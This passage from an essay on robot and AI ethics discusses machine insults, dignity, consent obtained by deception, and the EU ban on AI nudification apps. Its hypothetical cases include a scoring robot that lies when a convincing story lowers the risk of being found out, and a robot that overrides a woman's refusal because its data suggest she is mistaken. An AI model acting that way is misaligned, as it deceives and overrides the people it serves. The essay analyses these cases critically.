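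The experiment shows that a machine's words can affect people who know that a machine is speaking, but not that a single insult harms anyone. The players heard a series of remarks, and the difference between the groups may come partly from praise that helped, not only from criticism that hurt. Playing slightly worse for an afternoon is also a very small loss, though the same decline would matter more if it happened while someone was sorting her medicines.

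Evidence of much greater damage comes from research on childhood abuse. *Comparative relationships between physical and verbal abuse of children, life course mental well-being and trends in exposure* (Mark Bellis and colleagues, BMJ Open, 2025) combined seven surveys of 20,687 adults in England and Wales. The surveys asked about abuse by adults at home during childhood and measured current mental wellbeing. The odds in the table are adjusted for social and demographic differences between the groups.

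| Abuse in childhood | Share with low wellbeing as adults | Odds of low wellbeing, compared with no abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | 16% | 1 |
| Physical only | 22.5% | 1.52 |
| Verbal only | 24% | 1.64 |
| Both | 29% | 2.15 |

Verbal abuse was associated with low wellbeing about as strongly as physical abuse was, which is a good reason to reject the old saying that words never hurt. But the people who reported verbal abuse were describing how the adults they depended on treated them, which is very different from one remark by a stranger or a machine. The surveys also relied on memory, and adults who feel low may recall more insults. Families in which parents insult their children may differ in other ways, such as neglect, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the difference in wellbeing the words caused.

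A thousand insults may do serious damage even if removing any one of them would have changed nothing. The counterfactual account of harm would then treat each insult as harmless, and a robot that scored each remark separately could deliver all thousand without counting any harm. A robot that insults someone once a day will do so 365 times a year. Designers therefore have to judge the habit of insulting, which they can do without proving that any particular remark left the person worse off.

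### Can a machine insult anyone?

One view is that an insult must express contempt, so a robot that has none can say insulting words but cannot insult anyone. This would explain why people laugh when an old friend calls them an idiot but bristle at a polite sneer. They respond to the attitude behind the words. Simester and von Hirsch suggest a similar condition, that the speaker intends the words as derogatory. One player in the Carnegie Mellon experiment seems to have agreed, saying that he disliked what the robot said but couldn't blame it, because somebody had programmed it like that.

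On the rival view, the insult lies in the public meaning of the words or treatment. A sign that bars an ethnic group from a restaurant insults its members even if the man who painted it felt no contempt for them. Waldron's account of hate speech depends on this view, since he locates the damage in the published message and regards the speaker's feelings as a distraction. Treatment can carry such a meaning without any words. If the robot always answers for the woman when a visitor asks how she slept, it treats her as someone whose own answer isn't worth waiting for.

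People hear meanings in robots' words that nobody put there. *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, by Jackson and Williams, describes experiments in which people read or watched an exchange where a robot asked someone to clarify a morally objectionable request. The paper gives the example of a robot ordered to "break her phone" when "her" could refer to either of two women. The robot asks whose phone it should break, but only because its software clears up ambiguities before it checks whether an action is permissible. In the experiments, people who saw the robot ask for clarification thought it was willing to violate the relevant moral norm, and they came to find the act more permissible themselves.

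In another experiment, Jackson and Williams varied how politely a robot refused an order and how objectionable the order was. People judged a blunt refusal of a mildly objectionable order too harsh, and they liked the robot less. They also judged a polite refusal of a seriously objectionable order not harsh enough. So people expect a robot's tone to fit the occasion, much as they would expect a person's to. However, Jackson and Williams's studies of clarifying questions did not include a human speaker for comparison.

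These results show how listeners react, and listeners might be mistaken. But the public meaning of a remark depends on the speaker's role as well as on the dictionary meaning of the words. A parrot that squawks "stupid" can startle its owner without insulting her, because nobody relies on a parrot's opinions. The care robot watches the woman struggle with her pill box, addresses her directly, and tells her things all day that she is supposed to take seriously. When it calls her stupid in the same voice, the remark plays the same role in the conversation as a human carer's insult would.

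On either view, the original speaker may be a human. If the manufacturer's staff wrote the line because they find old people ridiculous, the robot delivers their contempt much as a letter would, and even someone who thinks an insult requires contempt can call it an insult. More often, nobody will have written the line. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that its language model sometimes belittles confused customers, but doesn't fix it because the repair would delay a release. The staff may feel no contempt for anybody, but their decision still expresses how little the customers' treatment matters to them. It also makes the company the source of the later remarks in a way that it wasn't the source of the earlier ones.

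A company can also take a message back. If it apologises, corrects the model and tells the woman that the remark did not represent its opinion of her, she has some reason to treat the insult as a malfunction. If it replies that language models are unpredictable and that she accepted the terms of service, the company itself has insulted her.

Of the cases that go undiscovered, the remark she never hears is the weakest example of harm. It hurts and offends nobody, and it doesn't damage her reputation because no visitor hears it. If the robot has no contempt, there is no hidden attitude to object to, and words without an audience have hardly any public meaning. The robot that crosses the neighbour's flat, by contrast, enters a place where it has no right to be. Anyone who finds the remark in the robot's log should still correct the fault, because she may be wearing her hearing aids next time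 and hear what the robot says.

### Three kinds of dignity in the washing case

Some years later the woman has dementia, and the robot washes her in front of visitors. She never notices, and the visitors keep quiet. Many people feel this offends her dignity, but "dignity" can mean at least three things.

Dignity may be felt self-respect, a person's sense of her own worth. It may be social standing, the regard in which other people hold her and the way they treat her. Or it may be a status that nobody can lose, which Kant attributed to every person on the ground that persons, unlike things, have no price. The washing can affect these in different ways:

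| What happens afterwards | Felt self-respect | Social standing | Status that cannot be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never notices, and the visitors treat her as before | Undamaged | Undamaged | Intact, but perhaps violated |
| She never notices, and the visitors joke about it in the building | Undamaged | Damaged | Intact, but perhaps violated |
| She understands in a clear moment and is ashamed | Damaged | Undamaged, if the visitors stay respectful | Intact, but perhaps violated |

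Treatment can damage a person's self-respect only by affecting her mind, although she need not remember the treatment. A woman whom visitors often see undressed while a machine washes her may become withdrawn without being able to say why. Her social standing can fall without her noticing, as when someone circulates a sexual deepfake that its subject never sees. It may fall even if the visitors tell no one what they saw. After watching a machine scrub her like a pan, they may start to discuss her in her presence as if she were not there.

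The last column looks paradoxical because it is hard to see how the robot could do anything to a status that nobody can take away. In his lectures on dignity, Waldron proposes to start from law instead of moral philosophy. *Rank Among Equals* (2015), a review of that work, explains that he derives the modern idea of dignity from the older idea of rank. On this approach, everyone now has the kind of high standing that once belonged to nobles. The comparison helps with the paradox because rank can be violated without being lowered. A defendant who spits at a judge violates her rank, and she can have him punished because she is still a judge. In the same way, the robot can violate the woman's dignity and leave it intact, which would be a harmless wrong.

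American tort law contains a similar idea. A draft by the American Law Institute (2015) discusses battery by touching that offends "a reasonable sense of dignity". Because the sense of dignity must be reasonable, someone who politely taps a stranger's shoulder in a cinema to ask him to turn off his phone is not liable, even if the stranger is offended. In its 1965 restatement of the law, the Institute considered someone who kisses a sleeper without waking her to be liable. That supports the idea that an affront to dignity can go unnoticed. It doesn't settle the washing case, because the woman needs somebody to wash her, and the complaint is that the robot let other people watch.

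In *What does it Mean to Harm a Person*, Sorgner (2020) criticizes the Kantian version of dignity. He argues that it depends on a sharp division between persons and things, which many people no longer believe in because biology suggests only gradual differences between humans and other animals. He also objects to how German law has used it. Germany banned peep shows as a violation of the dancers' dignity, even when a dancer wanted to earn her living that way, so others overruled her choice in the name of a status that was supposed to protect her.

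The first objection has less force against Waldron, because a legal rank doesn't need an immaterial soul. Parliaments can give everybody a rank, just as they can give everybody a vote. The peep-show ban is more worrying for any account that lets experts declare a person's dignity violated whatever she says. A robot built on such an account might refuse to let a lucid woman keep the bathroom door open while she talks to her sister.

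### Macklin's charge

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in *Dignity Is a Useless Concept* (2003) that appeals to dignity in medical ethics either vaguely restate more precise ideas or are mere slogans. In her view, dignity means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy, which requires doctors to obtain informed consent, protect confidentiality and avoid discrimination and abuse.

The German dancer's case is a problem for the claim that dignity and respect for autonomy are the same idea. People cited dignity as a reason to stop a competent adult from doing what she had chosen, so they meant something other than respect for autonomy. Macklin could fairly answer that they were wrong to cite it, and that this kind of mistake happens when a legislature relies on an idea it cannot define.

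A patient who has lost her autonomy is a better test. The woman with dementia no longer decides who may see her undressed, so it isn't obvious whose autonomy the robot fails to respect. Macklin's best answer is that the woman's earlier wishes still count. If she was a private person who always locked the bathroom door, the robot overrides a choice she made when she was able to make one. That answer works well in her case, and it explains why a former life model who never cared about nudity might have less to complain about.

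The appeal to autonomy does not work for someone who never had any. Suppose a man has had a profound cognitive disability from birth, has never formed a view about nakedness and has no living relatives. Most people would still want the robot to close the door so that he is not seen naked. Macklin can say that respect for persons includes protecting those who cannot decide for themselves. That easily explains protecting him from injury or distress, but protecting him from being seen, when being seen does him no damage, needs some further reason, which is usually called "dignity".

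Macklin discussed a case close to this one, in which medical students practise procedures on people who have just died. She denied that dignity was at stake, since a corpse is no longer a person, and held that any reason for restraint comes from the wishes and feelings of the living. Feinberg gives a similar example of a widow who learns that researchers have smashed her late husband's face in an experiment. He calls her reaction profound offence, because just knowing about the act is enough to cause it. But as Brubaker explains, people who feel profound offence are upset because they think the act is wrong, so the widow would not accept that the researchers' only mistake was to let her find out.

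Macklin is right that people often say "dignity" in place of a reason they could state more clearly, and designers should ask for that reason before they put the word into a specification. For the man who never had autonomy, the reason seems to be that exposing him to onlookers, with no benefit to him, treats him as someone whose exposure doesn't matter. Whether exposure is disrespectful depends largely on convention, since nakedness means something different in a bathhouse. Convention also determines which words are insulting, but Simester and von Hirsch are surely right that contempt is wrong even though convention determines how people express it.

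### Dignity and care robots

Amanda Sharkey discusses these ambiguities in *Robots and Human Dignity* (2014), a paper on the care of older people. She notes that writers use "dignity" in contradictory ways, sometimes for a worth that every person always has and sometimes for things that a person can have more or less of. She assesses robots using the capability approach, associated with Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which holds that a life worthy of human dignity depends on what a person is actually able to do and be.

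Sharkey's method covers what a person can do as well as how he feels. A robot that helps a frail man get out of bed or wash by himself restores abilities he had lost, and so may increase his dignity, even if he thinks the machine looks ridiculous. A robot that keeps him safe by blocking the door, or that gives his family an excuse to stay away, reduces his freedom of movement or his contact with other people. We can use the method to identify such a loss even if he never complains.

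The capability approach is less helpful when the robot washes the woman in front of visitors, because she can do as much afterwards as before. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities does include being able to be treated as a dignified being of equal worth, and the washing plainly falls short of that. But a designer who hoped to explain dignity in terms of capabilities would be reasoning in a circle, because the list already includes dignity. Sharkey herself concludes that the approach needs further work and empirical study before it fits the last part of people's lives.

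Suppose the designers teach the robot to close the bathroom door, then add a camera so that it can call for help if the woman falls. A program checks the images and deletes them, and no human sees them. Her self-respect and her standing are safe, and the camera gives her some protection. Whether it violates a status that cannot be lost depends on whether the program counts as an onlooker. It probably doesn't, since nobody learns what she looks like or treats her exposure as unimportant. The answer changes if the company keeps the images to train its next model and lets its staff label them, even if she never finds out and they never learn her name.

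## What consent changes

If the company that keeps images from the woman's bathroom had asked her while she was still lucid, and she had agreed knowing that staff would label the images, most people would drop their objection, even though the images would be the same. Sommers's *Commonsense Consent* (2020) quotes the legal theorist Heidi Hurd's remark that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". Pozen and Levinson (2026) also observe that consent distinguishes neighbourliness from trespass throughout American law.

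Leben's question lists consent alongside insults, lies and trespass, but a robot can't violate a person's consent without doing something else, such as combing their hair, filming them or entering their home. If the woman refuses the comb and the robot leaves it in the drawer, nothing has happened to her. Combing her hair anyway would violate her consent, though the same strokes would be a favour if she had agreed. Designers therefore have to decide how a yes or a no changes the status of everything else the robot might do, rather than count lack of consent as a separate loss alongside bruises and stolen money.

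### Evidence, permission or part of the definition

On the evidence account, consent matters because it shows what a person prefers. Leben's ethics engine uses consent this way when it lets people correct the values the machine has assigned to them.

On the permission account, consent removes a wrong. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, explains this in terms of rights. By default, other people may not touch our bodies or interfere with our property. When we consent, we give up a specific right against a specific act. A customer who lets a hairdresser cut her hair has not let him stroke her hand, and she can usually withdraw her permission halfway through.

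On one account, consent is part of the definition of harm. Feinberg's narrower definition counts only wrongful setbacks to a person's interests, so it excludes setbacks she freely accepted, because those don't wrong her. Others might count every touch without consent as a harm, even if it is painless.

Suppose the woman agrees to a hip operation. The surgeon cuts through muscle, and she is in pain for weeks. Though nobody is at fault, she never walks as well as before and can no longer climb her stairs. On the evidence account, her agreement showed that the operation was a reasonable risk by her own standards. On the permission account, the operation damaged her but didn't wrong her. Under Feinberg's narrower definition, it didn't harm her at all, which is odd given the result. This matters little in criminal law, where the point is to decide whom to punish, but it could be dangerous in a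 surgical robot. Once she had signed the form, no cut would count as harm, and a robot that only minimised harm would have no reason to prefer a small incision to a large one.

The hair-combing case is the opposite, since she refused and the combing does no damage. On the permission account, the robot wrongs her because she said no. On the evidence account, her refusal is strong evidence that she doesn't want her hair combed, but other evidence could outweigh it. If the robot's records show that she is more cheerful on days when her hair is tidy, it might conclude that she is mistaken about what she wants and comb her hair anyway.

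If unwanted touching is a harm by definition, the combing is a harm. But Dougherty points out that if violating consent counts as a harm, then saying an act is wrong because it harms someone is no longer an alternative to saying it is wrong because the person didn't consent.

The law on surgery fits the permission account best. Sommers explains that in American law an operation without consent is a battery, a wrongful touching, even if the doctor means well and the patient is unharmed. In a 1915 Michigan case, the trial judge told the jury that it made no difference how successful the operation was or how much the patient needed it.

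### Predicting a yes

Suppose a care home's program predicts whether residents would agree to have their hair combed while they sleep, and it is right 99 per cent of the time. If 990 of the 1,000 residents would agree, a program that predicts "yes" for everybody would be just as accurate. But it would be wrong about all ten residents who would refuse, and they are the people a consent requirement mainly protects.

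Now suppose the program is also 99 per cent accurate about the residents who would refuse. On the evidence account, using it could be better than asking, because people sometimes agree out of politeness or mishear the question. If their spoken answers matched their real preferences only 97 per cent of the time, a robot built to satisfy preferences should rely on the program and stop asking.

On the permission account, the robot still has nobody's permission. Dougherty holds that people waive exactly the rights they intend to waive, and a resident who has never considered the question has formed no such intention. Similarly, a bank would have no right to send its customers' money to charities, even if it could predict just as accurately which ones they would support.

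If the robot had asked, the resident could have agreed for Sundays only, or refused that day for no reason. A defender of the evidence account could fairly reply that she lost very little if she would have agreed anyway, and her complaint may be slight. But a program that predicts she will agree treats an unexplained refusal as a prediction error, while on the permission account the refusal is binding and she doesn't have to explain it.

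### Emergencies

Doctors sometimes operate on unconscious patients without their consent. Sommers cites a statement of the legal rule, under which surgery on a competent adult without consent is battery "absent an emergency". In an emergency, the doctor acts without permission but has a good enough reason. That description is more accurate than "presumed consent", as people often call it, because the patient hasn't consented to anything. According to Dougherty, most rights theorists accept that some benefits justify infringing a right, though whoever infringes it may still owe an apology or compensation.

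If the woman's heart stops and the robot can restart it, the robot has the strongest possible reason to act without her consent, because she can't answer, she will die if it waits, and nobody knows of any refusal. The robot should do only what can't wait, so that she can decide about the rest when she wakes up. A known refusal matters even when a life is at stake. Sommers gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness, whom doctors may not force to accept a blood transfusion.

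The accuracy of the prediction matters less than whether the person can be asked and what could happen in the meantime. A paramedic who is only 90 per cent sure that a stranger would want to be revived should go ahead, while a robot that is 99 per cent sure about the combing should wait until morning and ask. The paramedic can't ask and the stranger may die, but that doesn't justify acting on predictions in general. A company that used its customers' recordings because they "would have agreed" could normally have asked them, and may have chosen not to because some would have said no.

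Predictions of what a person would want should count for more when the person will never be able to answer. Once the woman has dementia, she will still need washing, so somebody has to decide how to do it, and a program that has learned her habits might guess better than a new carer. But nobody needs to comb her hair while she sleeps, especially after she refused while she was able to.

### A yes obtained by a lie

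Nobody asked the forum members in the Zurich experiment for permission. When someone does ask but lies to get consent, people disagree about whether that consent counts.

Dougherty argues that consent obtained by a lie isn't valid if the lie conceals a deal breaker, a fact that would have made the person refuse. In one of his examples, you agree to let a friend dye your hair chestnut brown, but the friend knows the dye is pink. In another, Aisha wants to leave her dog in the flat of a man who loathes Chihuahuas. She tells him it is a Great Dane, he hands over his key, and he comes home to a Chihuahua. He never agreed to let in a Chihuahua, so Aisha has in effect trespassed.

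Dougherty applies the same reasoning to sex. If a woman won't sleep with soldiers and a soldier lies to her about having served, her consent to sex with him is not valid. Since sex without valid consent is seriously wrong, he concludes that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong. In *Lies, Control, and Consent* (2018), as Sommers reports it, Bromwich and Millum hold that a woman who asks whether a man is single, and makes clear that she won't sleep with him otherwise, waives only her right against sex with a single man.

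Many people think lying about a job or hair colour is minor, while impersonating someone's partner is serious. To defend this view, they need to distinguish the central features of a sexual encounter from the peripheral ones. Dougherty objects that this lets other people decide what should matter in someone's sex life. If the distinction instead depends on what matters to the person deceived, every deal breaker is central.

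Dougherty admits that the most troubling case for his view is one in which nobody lies. Candace stores some antique skis in Courtney's basement with Courtney's agreement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney did not validly consent, but says that Candace is blameless because she could not have known. His position is consistent, but it means that people can hardly ever be certain they have anyone's consent. A robot that had to be certain of consent before acting could do almost nothing. Designers need only the narrower rule that a robot must not get someone to agree by hiding something it has reason to think might change their answer.

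Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, offer a different explanation. They think the deceived person's consent is valid but may not cover the act that took place. Its scope depends partly on the conventions of language, so secretly removing a condom makes sex nonconsensual, while a white lie does not. *Consent and Deception*, another reply to Dougherty, defends the more lenient view that some deceptions are much less serious than others, and that a serious one may be wrong for reasons that have little to do with consent.

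Suppose the woman lets the robot comb her hair on condition that its camera is off, and the robot falsely says that it is. On Dougherty's view, she hasn't consented to the combing. On the lenient view, she may have consented to it, and the robot's offences would be lying to her and filming her. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa could agree with Dougherty, because she stated the condition and her words permitted combing only with the camera off. Their answer would be less clear if she had cared about the camera but never mentioned it.

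### What ordinary people call consent

Sommers tested whether ordinary people think that lies cancel consent. American adults recruited online read short stories in which somebody lies about a known deal breaker. In most of the studies, they rated from 0 to 100 how far the deceived person had consented. The table also includes two stories without a lie, for comparison.

| Story | Average consent rating |
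|---|---|
| Police lie about what they are searching a flat for | 82 |
| A man lies about being married to a woman who refuses to sleep with married men | 77 |
| A seller tells the buyers of a house that it has no termites | 73 |
| A doctor lies about whether insurance covers ankle surgery | 67 |
| A doctor lies about whether insurance covers bunion surgery | 42 |
| A man threatens to reveal a woman's secret unless she sleeps with him | 31 |
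| A man gets into bed with his twin brother's girlfriend, who takes him for his brother | 26 |
| A doctor operates on a bunion after the patient has refused | 8 |

Of the 100 people who read about the married man, only 12 per cent gave a rating below the midpoint, and 32 per cent gave the maximum. Of the 97 who read about the ankle surgery, 66 per cent gave a rating above the midpoint. Readers still blamed the liars, and on average they rated the married man's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness.

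Perhaps these people meant only that the victim had said yes. To check, Sommers had 111 people read either a similar story about a married man's lie or the one about the threat over the secret. The woman goes along in both, and an earlier group had judged the lie and the threat about equally wrong. The average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat, so people do distinguish consent from merely going along.

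The bunion study is closest to the situation of a care robot. A patient who is about to have an anaesthetic for another operation wants her bunion fixed too, but only if her insurance will pay. Half of the 101 participants read that the doctor falsely told her it would, and she agreed. The other half read that he told her the truth, she refused, and he operated anyway. Participants thought the lying doctor deserved less punishment for operating, with an average rating of 5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.2 for the doctor who ignored her refusal. Sommers takes this as evidence that people think consent makes a moral difference even when it is obtained by deception.

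Even so, 42 is below the midpoint. When participants voted as jurors, 60 per cent said the lying doctor had committed battery, which their instructions defined as intentional touching without authorisation. For the doctor who ignored a refusal, the figure was 69 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Sommers's claim that most people think consent is compatible with fraud therefore fits the stories about marriage and police searches much better than the story about the lying doctor.

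Another of her experiments, with 604 people, compared different kinds of lie. In one story, a volunteer called Brett lets a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to be useful. The professor lies either about whether the students will learn anything or about which part of the body he will examine. Participants thought usefulness mattered more to Brett, but said the lie about the body part did more to undermine his consent. On Dougherty's account, the lie about whether the students will learn should undermine it more if usefulness was Brett's deal breaker.

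Sommers doesn't think the law should simply follow these opinions. She objects that the popular view applies one standard to everybody, whereas consent is meant to let people decide for themselves what matters. Designers also have reason to be cautious, because a robot trained on the public's answers to "Did she consent?" could learn that a lie about the price leaves a patient's consent largely intact. If they used those answers, they would also need a rule against lying to get a yes, which Sommers's participants would probably support.

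### Influence without touching

A robot that always asks before touching a person can still change what happens in her body. In *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, Douglas (2025) asks when such a change infringes her right against bodily interference. He is sure that it can do so without harming her. For example, a doctor who secretly injects someone with an effective vaccine that has no side effects infringes the right, though perhaps with good enough reason.

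Trespass doesn't require touching either, because someone could remove most of the oxygen from a sleeping guest's room without going in. Douglas's minimal account therefore covers both touching a person and significantly altering her body by means that don't work through her mind. The account leaves out a host who plays the sound of frying onions to a sleeping guest so that she produces more saliva. Stimulating her salivary glands with magnets would clearly be trespass, and Douglas finds it hard to see why the sound should be different.

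Douglas considers two tests for when influence counts as trespass. Under the first, influence is trespass whenever it is hard to resist. Truthfully warning a man about an escaped lion would then be trespass, because he can't stop his stress hormones from rising. Under the second, influence is trespass whenever it works through processes that don't respond to reasons. The warning is then acceptable, since the man would stay calm if he knew it was a prank, but wearing a perfume that sets off feelings of attraction on a date could be trespass. Douglas leaves the problem open, and notes that the answer will affect how we judge supermarkets that use bakery smells and computer games that use random rewards to keep people playing.

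Suppose the woman has been eating too little, and the robot plays the sound of frying onions at noon to make her hungry. If it has told her what the sound is for and she has agreed, it doesn't trespass on any of these accounts, because she has waived the right. Designers can therefore avoid the dilemma by getting her consent to any effect they plan in advance. The robot can't ask permission before every remark that might quicken her pulse, but the test of reasons is a useful guide in those cases. A warning about a wet floor gives her a reason to be careful, whereas music chosen to keep her awake and talking past her bedtime gives her no reason to stay up.

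### Sexual images of real people

A man downloads a colleague's portrait from their employer's website and uses an app to turn it into a realistic picture of her naked. She hasn't agreed to this, but he hasn't touched her or entered her home, so it is harder than in the combing case to say which of her rights he has violated.

If she finds out, she may be distressed for months. If he shows the picture to other people, they may think less of her or believe that she posed for it, which can damage her reputation even if she never hears about it. Her third complaint is that he used her likeness for something she never permitted. Labelling the picture as a fake would correct the false belief but wouldn't answer this complaint. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports that the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, joked that fake pictures of her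 in lingerie improved her appearance, but objected that opponents had passed them off as real. Someone could share her sense of humour and still object to a picture that nobody took for real.

Suppose the man looks at the picture alone and deletes it within the hour, so she suffers no distress or damage to her reputation. Only the use of her likeness remains, and whether it wrongs her depends on how the picture differs from a daydream. He doesn't need her permission to imagine her naked, however much she would dislike it. Consent matters only where a person already has a right, so a defender of the permission account has to show that she has a right over such pictures.

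The best argument that the picture wrongs her is probably that the app makes it from her own photograph. She supplied the photograph so that clients could recognise her, which didn't give anyone permission to make a nude image from it. Unlike a daydream, the result also looks like a record of her body that anyone could see. A pencil sketch from memory is somewhere in between. The undiscovered picture is therefore a plausible case of a harmless wrong, though a lesser one than the undiscovered rape that Gardner and Shute describe, because he hasn't used her body.

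In 2026 such images became an international scandal after Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, let users make sexualised pictures of real people. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions fake images of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) says that Grok contributed to millions of sexually explicit images made without consent, some of minors. X announced new limits on the tool, and several countries restricted access to the network.

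The European Union responded by adding a ban to its AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers sexual and intimate content made with AI without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies may not put a system that makes such content on the European market unless it has adequate safeguards. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

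Supporters of the ban appeal to all three complaints. Ta Nea's *Εφαρμογές «γυμνοποίησης»* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, lists the victims' health and safety, lasting psychological effects, and violations of dignity, autonomy and privacy as grounds for the ban. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, calls the images a form of gender-based violence. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, speaks of humiliation and exploitation. He adds in TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that victims previously had to seek a remedy after discovering an image, and that the ban stops such images "at source".

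The ban is narrower than these reasons. According to the press reports, the content must realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexual activity, without their consent. Nobody has to prove distress or a damaged reputation. The ban applies to AI systems that make such content, so it doesn't matter whether anyone shares the result. For pictures of adults, consent separates a lawful image from a forbidden one, much as it separates lawful surgery from battery. The ban on child sexual abuse material has no exception for consent.

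But the law doesn't protect people's control over their likeness in general. A crude sexual cartoon of the colleague would also use her likeness without permission, but it would fall outside the ban because it isn't realistic. The picture of Busch in a bikini might fall outside it too, because it doesn't necessarily show intimate parts, although pictures like it helped bring the ban about. The researcher Silvia Semenzin points out that what counts as intimate varies between cultures. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

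The man who deletes his picture within the hour may also escape the ban. Ta Nea reports that it extends to people who use these systems, but the AI Act as passed in 2024 exempts personal, non-professional use from the duties it places on users. Unless the amendment changed that, the ban would apply to the company that supplied the app, not to him. On the ban's first day, according to UA.News, a German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities meant to enforce the act.

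Semenzin also argues that whoever makes or shares such a picture should have to prove consent, so the victim doesn't have to prove its absence. The permission account supports her, because people start with their rights intact and anyone who claims an exception should be able to show it. An image generator can rarely check such a claim, since a user can upload a stranger's photograph and say he is the person in it. If it refuses all such requests, it will also refuse a woman who wants a nude picture of herself.

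## How a machine's rules could sort the five violations

An image generator that refuses every request for a nude picture follows a flat prohibition. Its designers could instead have assigned a penalty to using someone's likeness and let the program weigh that penalty against what the user wants. Designers face a similar choice for each of Leben's five violations, and they could make it in three ways.

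With a single score, the machine adds up everything bad that an act does to anyone and chooses the act with the lowest total. With a catalogue, the designers list types of harm, such as injury, distress and loss of standing, and give each type its own weight. With a split design, the machine first applies constraints that rule out any act that would wrong somebody, whether or not it would harm them, and then weighs the harms of the remaining acts.

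The same case can test all three. The old woman, who is still lucid, has a visitor who enjoys mocking her memory. She has just forgotten his wife's name, and the robot can tell that he is about to call her senile in front of her other guests. Asking him to be kind only encourages him. The robot could stop him by falsely telling him that a truck is about to tow his car. He would hurry downstairs, find the car where he left it, and come back after the conversation had moved on.

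### One score for everything

Suppose the insult would cause the woman 6 points of distress and the errand would cause the visitor 2. Silence scores 6 and the lie scores 2, so the robot lies. The scores don't include the lie itself, so if a true statement would get the visitor downstairs just as quickly, the robot would have no reason to prefer it.

The designers can add a penalty for losing people's trust. If the visitor works out that the robot lied, he may tell the woman's friends, who will then hesitate when the robot phones to say she is ill. Suppose this loss of trust adds 100 points and the chance of discovery is 5 per cent. The lie now scores 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7, and the robot keeps quiet. But a more convincing story with a 1 per cent chance of discovery scores 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 3, so the robot lies. As with the visits to the neighbour's flat, better concealment lowers the score.

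The single score still has advantages. It always gives an answer, and it accounts for how much is at stake. If the visitor were about to hit the woman, the lie would score much better, which is the result nearly everyone would want.

### Harm through inaction

The visitor, not the robot, would be insulting the woman. If the robot is responsible only for its own acts, silence scores 0 and the lie scores 2, so it stays silent. It lies only if its designers also adopt the second half of Asimov's First Law, which forbids allowing harm through inaction.

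If harm includes insults, that clause obliges the robot to police conversation. It would have to interrupt a card game whenever a teasing remark was likely to hurt more than the interruption. It would also have a reason to hide a cruel letter the woman's brother had sent her, or to cut off a phone call with a tactless friend. She might well prefer rude company to having a machine manage her social life.

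Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, propose a narrower duty for robots in health care. They point out that Asimov's clause blurs the difference between not harming people and helping them, which medical ethics treats as separate duties. They argue that designers must give each robot a "sphere of responsibility" based on its task and abilities. A care robot that can't climb stairs is not responsible for preventing accidents on the floor above, but if it notices one, it may be responsible for calling an ambulance.

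Some failures to act fall inside the robot's sphere. Hutler and colleagues argue that a surgical robot that leaves a sponge in a patient has caused the resulting infection, because it had taken on the operation. But they would not normally hold a robot responsible for harm that a competent adult chooses to risk. The woman invited the visitor and knows what he is like, so his remarks probably fall outside the robot's sphere. If she has asked the robot to read her letters aloud, though, it would fail at its own task by leaving out the unkind sentences.

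The weak point is that a company usually decides its robot's task, so it could leave emergencies out of the job description and then deny that the robot should have called for help. Hutler and colleagues offer a partial answer. They regard the choice of acceptable trade-offs as political and want democratic institutions to make it.

### A catalogue of harms

Hutler and colleagues also describe a "harm ontology", a structured account of how things can harm people. One of them is building it as a knowledge graph, a network that links objects, their attributes and people's vulnerabilities. A camera identifies what is in the room, and the program follows the links to find who is at risk. On this approach, whether an object is dangerous depends on who might be hurt and how. A marble is dangerous to a toddler who might swallow it, and to the old woman only if she might step on it.

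The graph will include harms that leave no physical mark. Hutler and colleagues list financial, psychological and emotional harms; dignitary and reputational harms, which lower a person's perceived social status; and aesthetic or cultural harms to people who value an object. An insult fits this scheme quite well. A joke about memory may be harmless to a student and painful to a woman who fears dementia, and the graph can represent this as a difference in vulnerability.

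The program also has to recognise when an effect matters. According to Hutler and colleagues, a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into someone's toe inconveniences them but doesn't harm them. A cleaning robot that knocks away a walking frame, however, may cause a serious injury. A surgical robot must treat a planned incision as acceptable and a nicked artery as a harm, although both are cuts.

Jebari and Greenberg (2026), in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, suggest finding all the attributes and vulnerabilities that belong in the graph by starting from verbs such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison". They call these thick harm verbs because each describes how something happens and also evaluates it. Human analysts, with help from language models, break each verb down into the objects, properties, mechanisms and conditions that a machine would need to track.

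To recognise poisoning, a care robot would need to know about substances, doses, ways into the body and a person's susceptibility. It would also need to know why a doctor who gives a patient the correct dose of a toxic drug isn't considered a poisoner. The same kind of analysis could be applied to "trespass", "deceive" and "humiliate". Trespass involves a boundary, someone with authority over it and a lack of permission, but it doesn't require damage. Analysts studying a list of harms would then have found a harmless wrong, and they would have to decide whether the robot should weigh it against other considerations or be prohibited from committing it.

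Verbs are a sensible place to start because people have been refining them for centuries. They are less helpful for violations too new to have an everyday verb, such as letting staff label images of a woman in her bathroom. The meanings of words such as "abuse" also keep changing.

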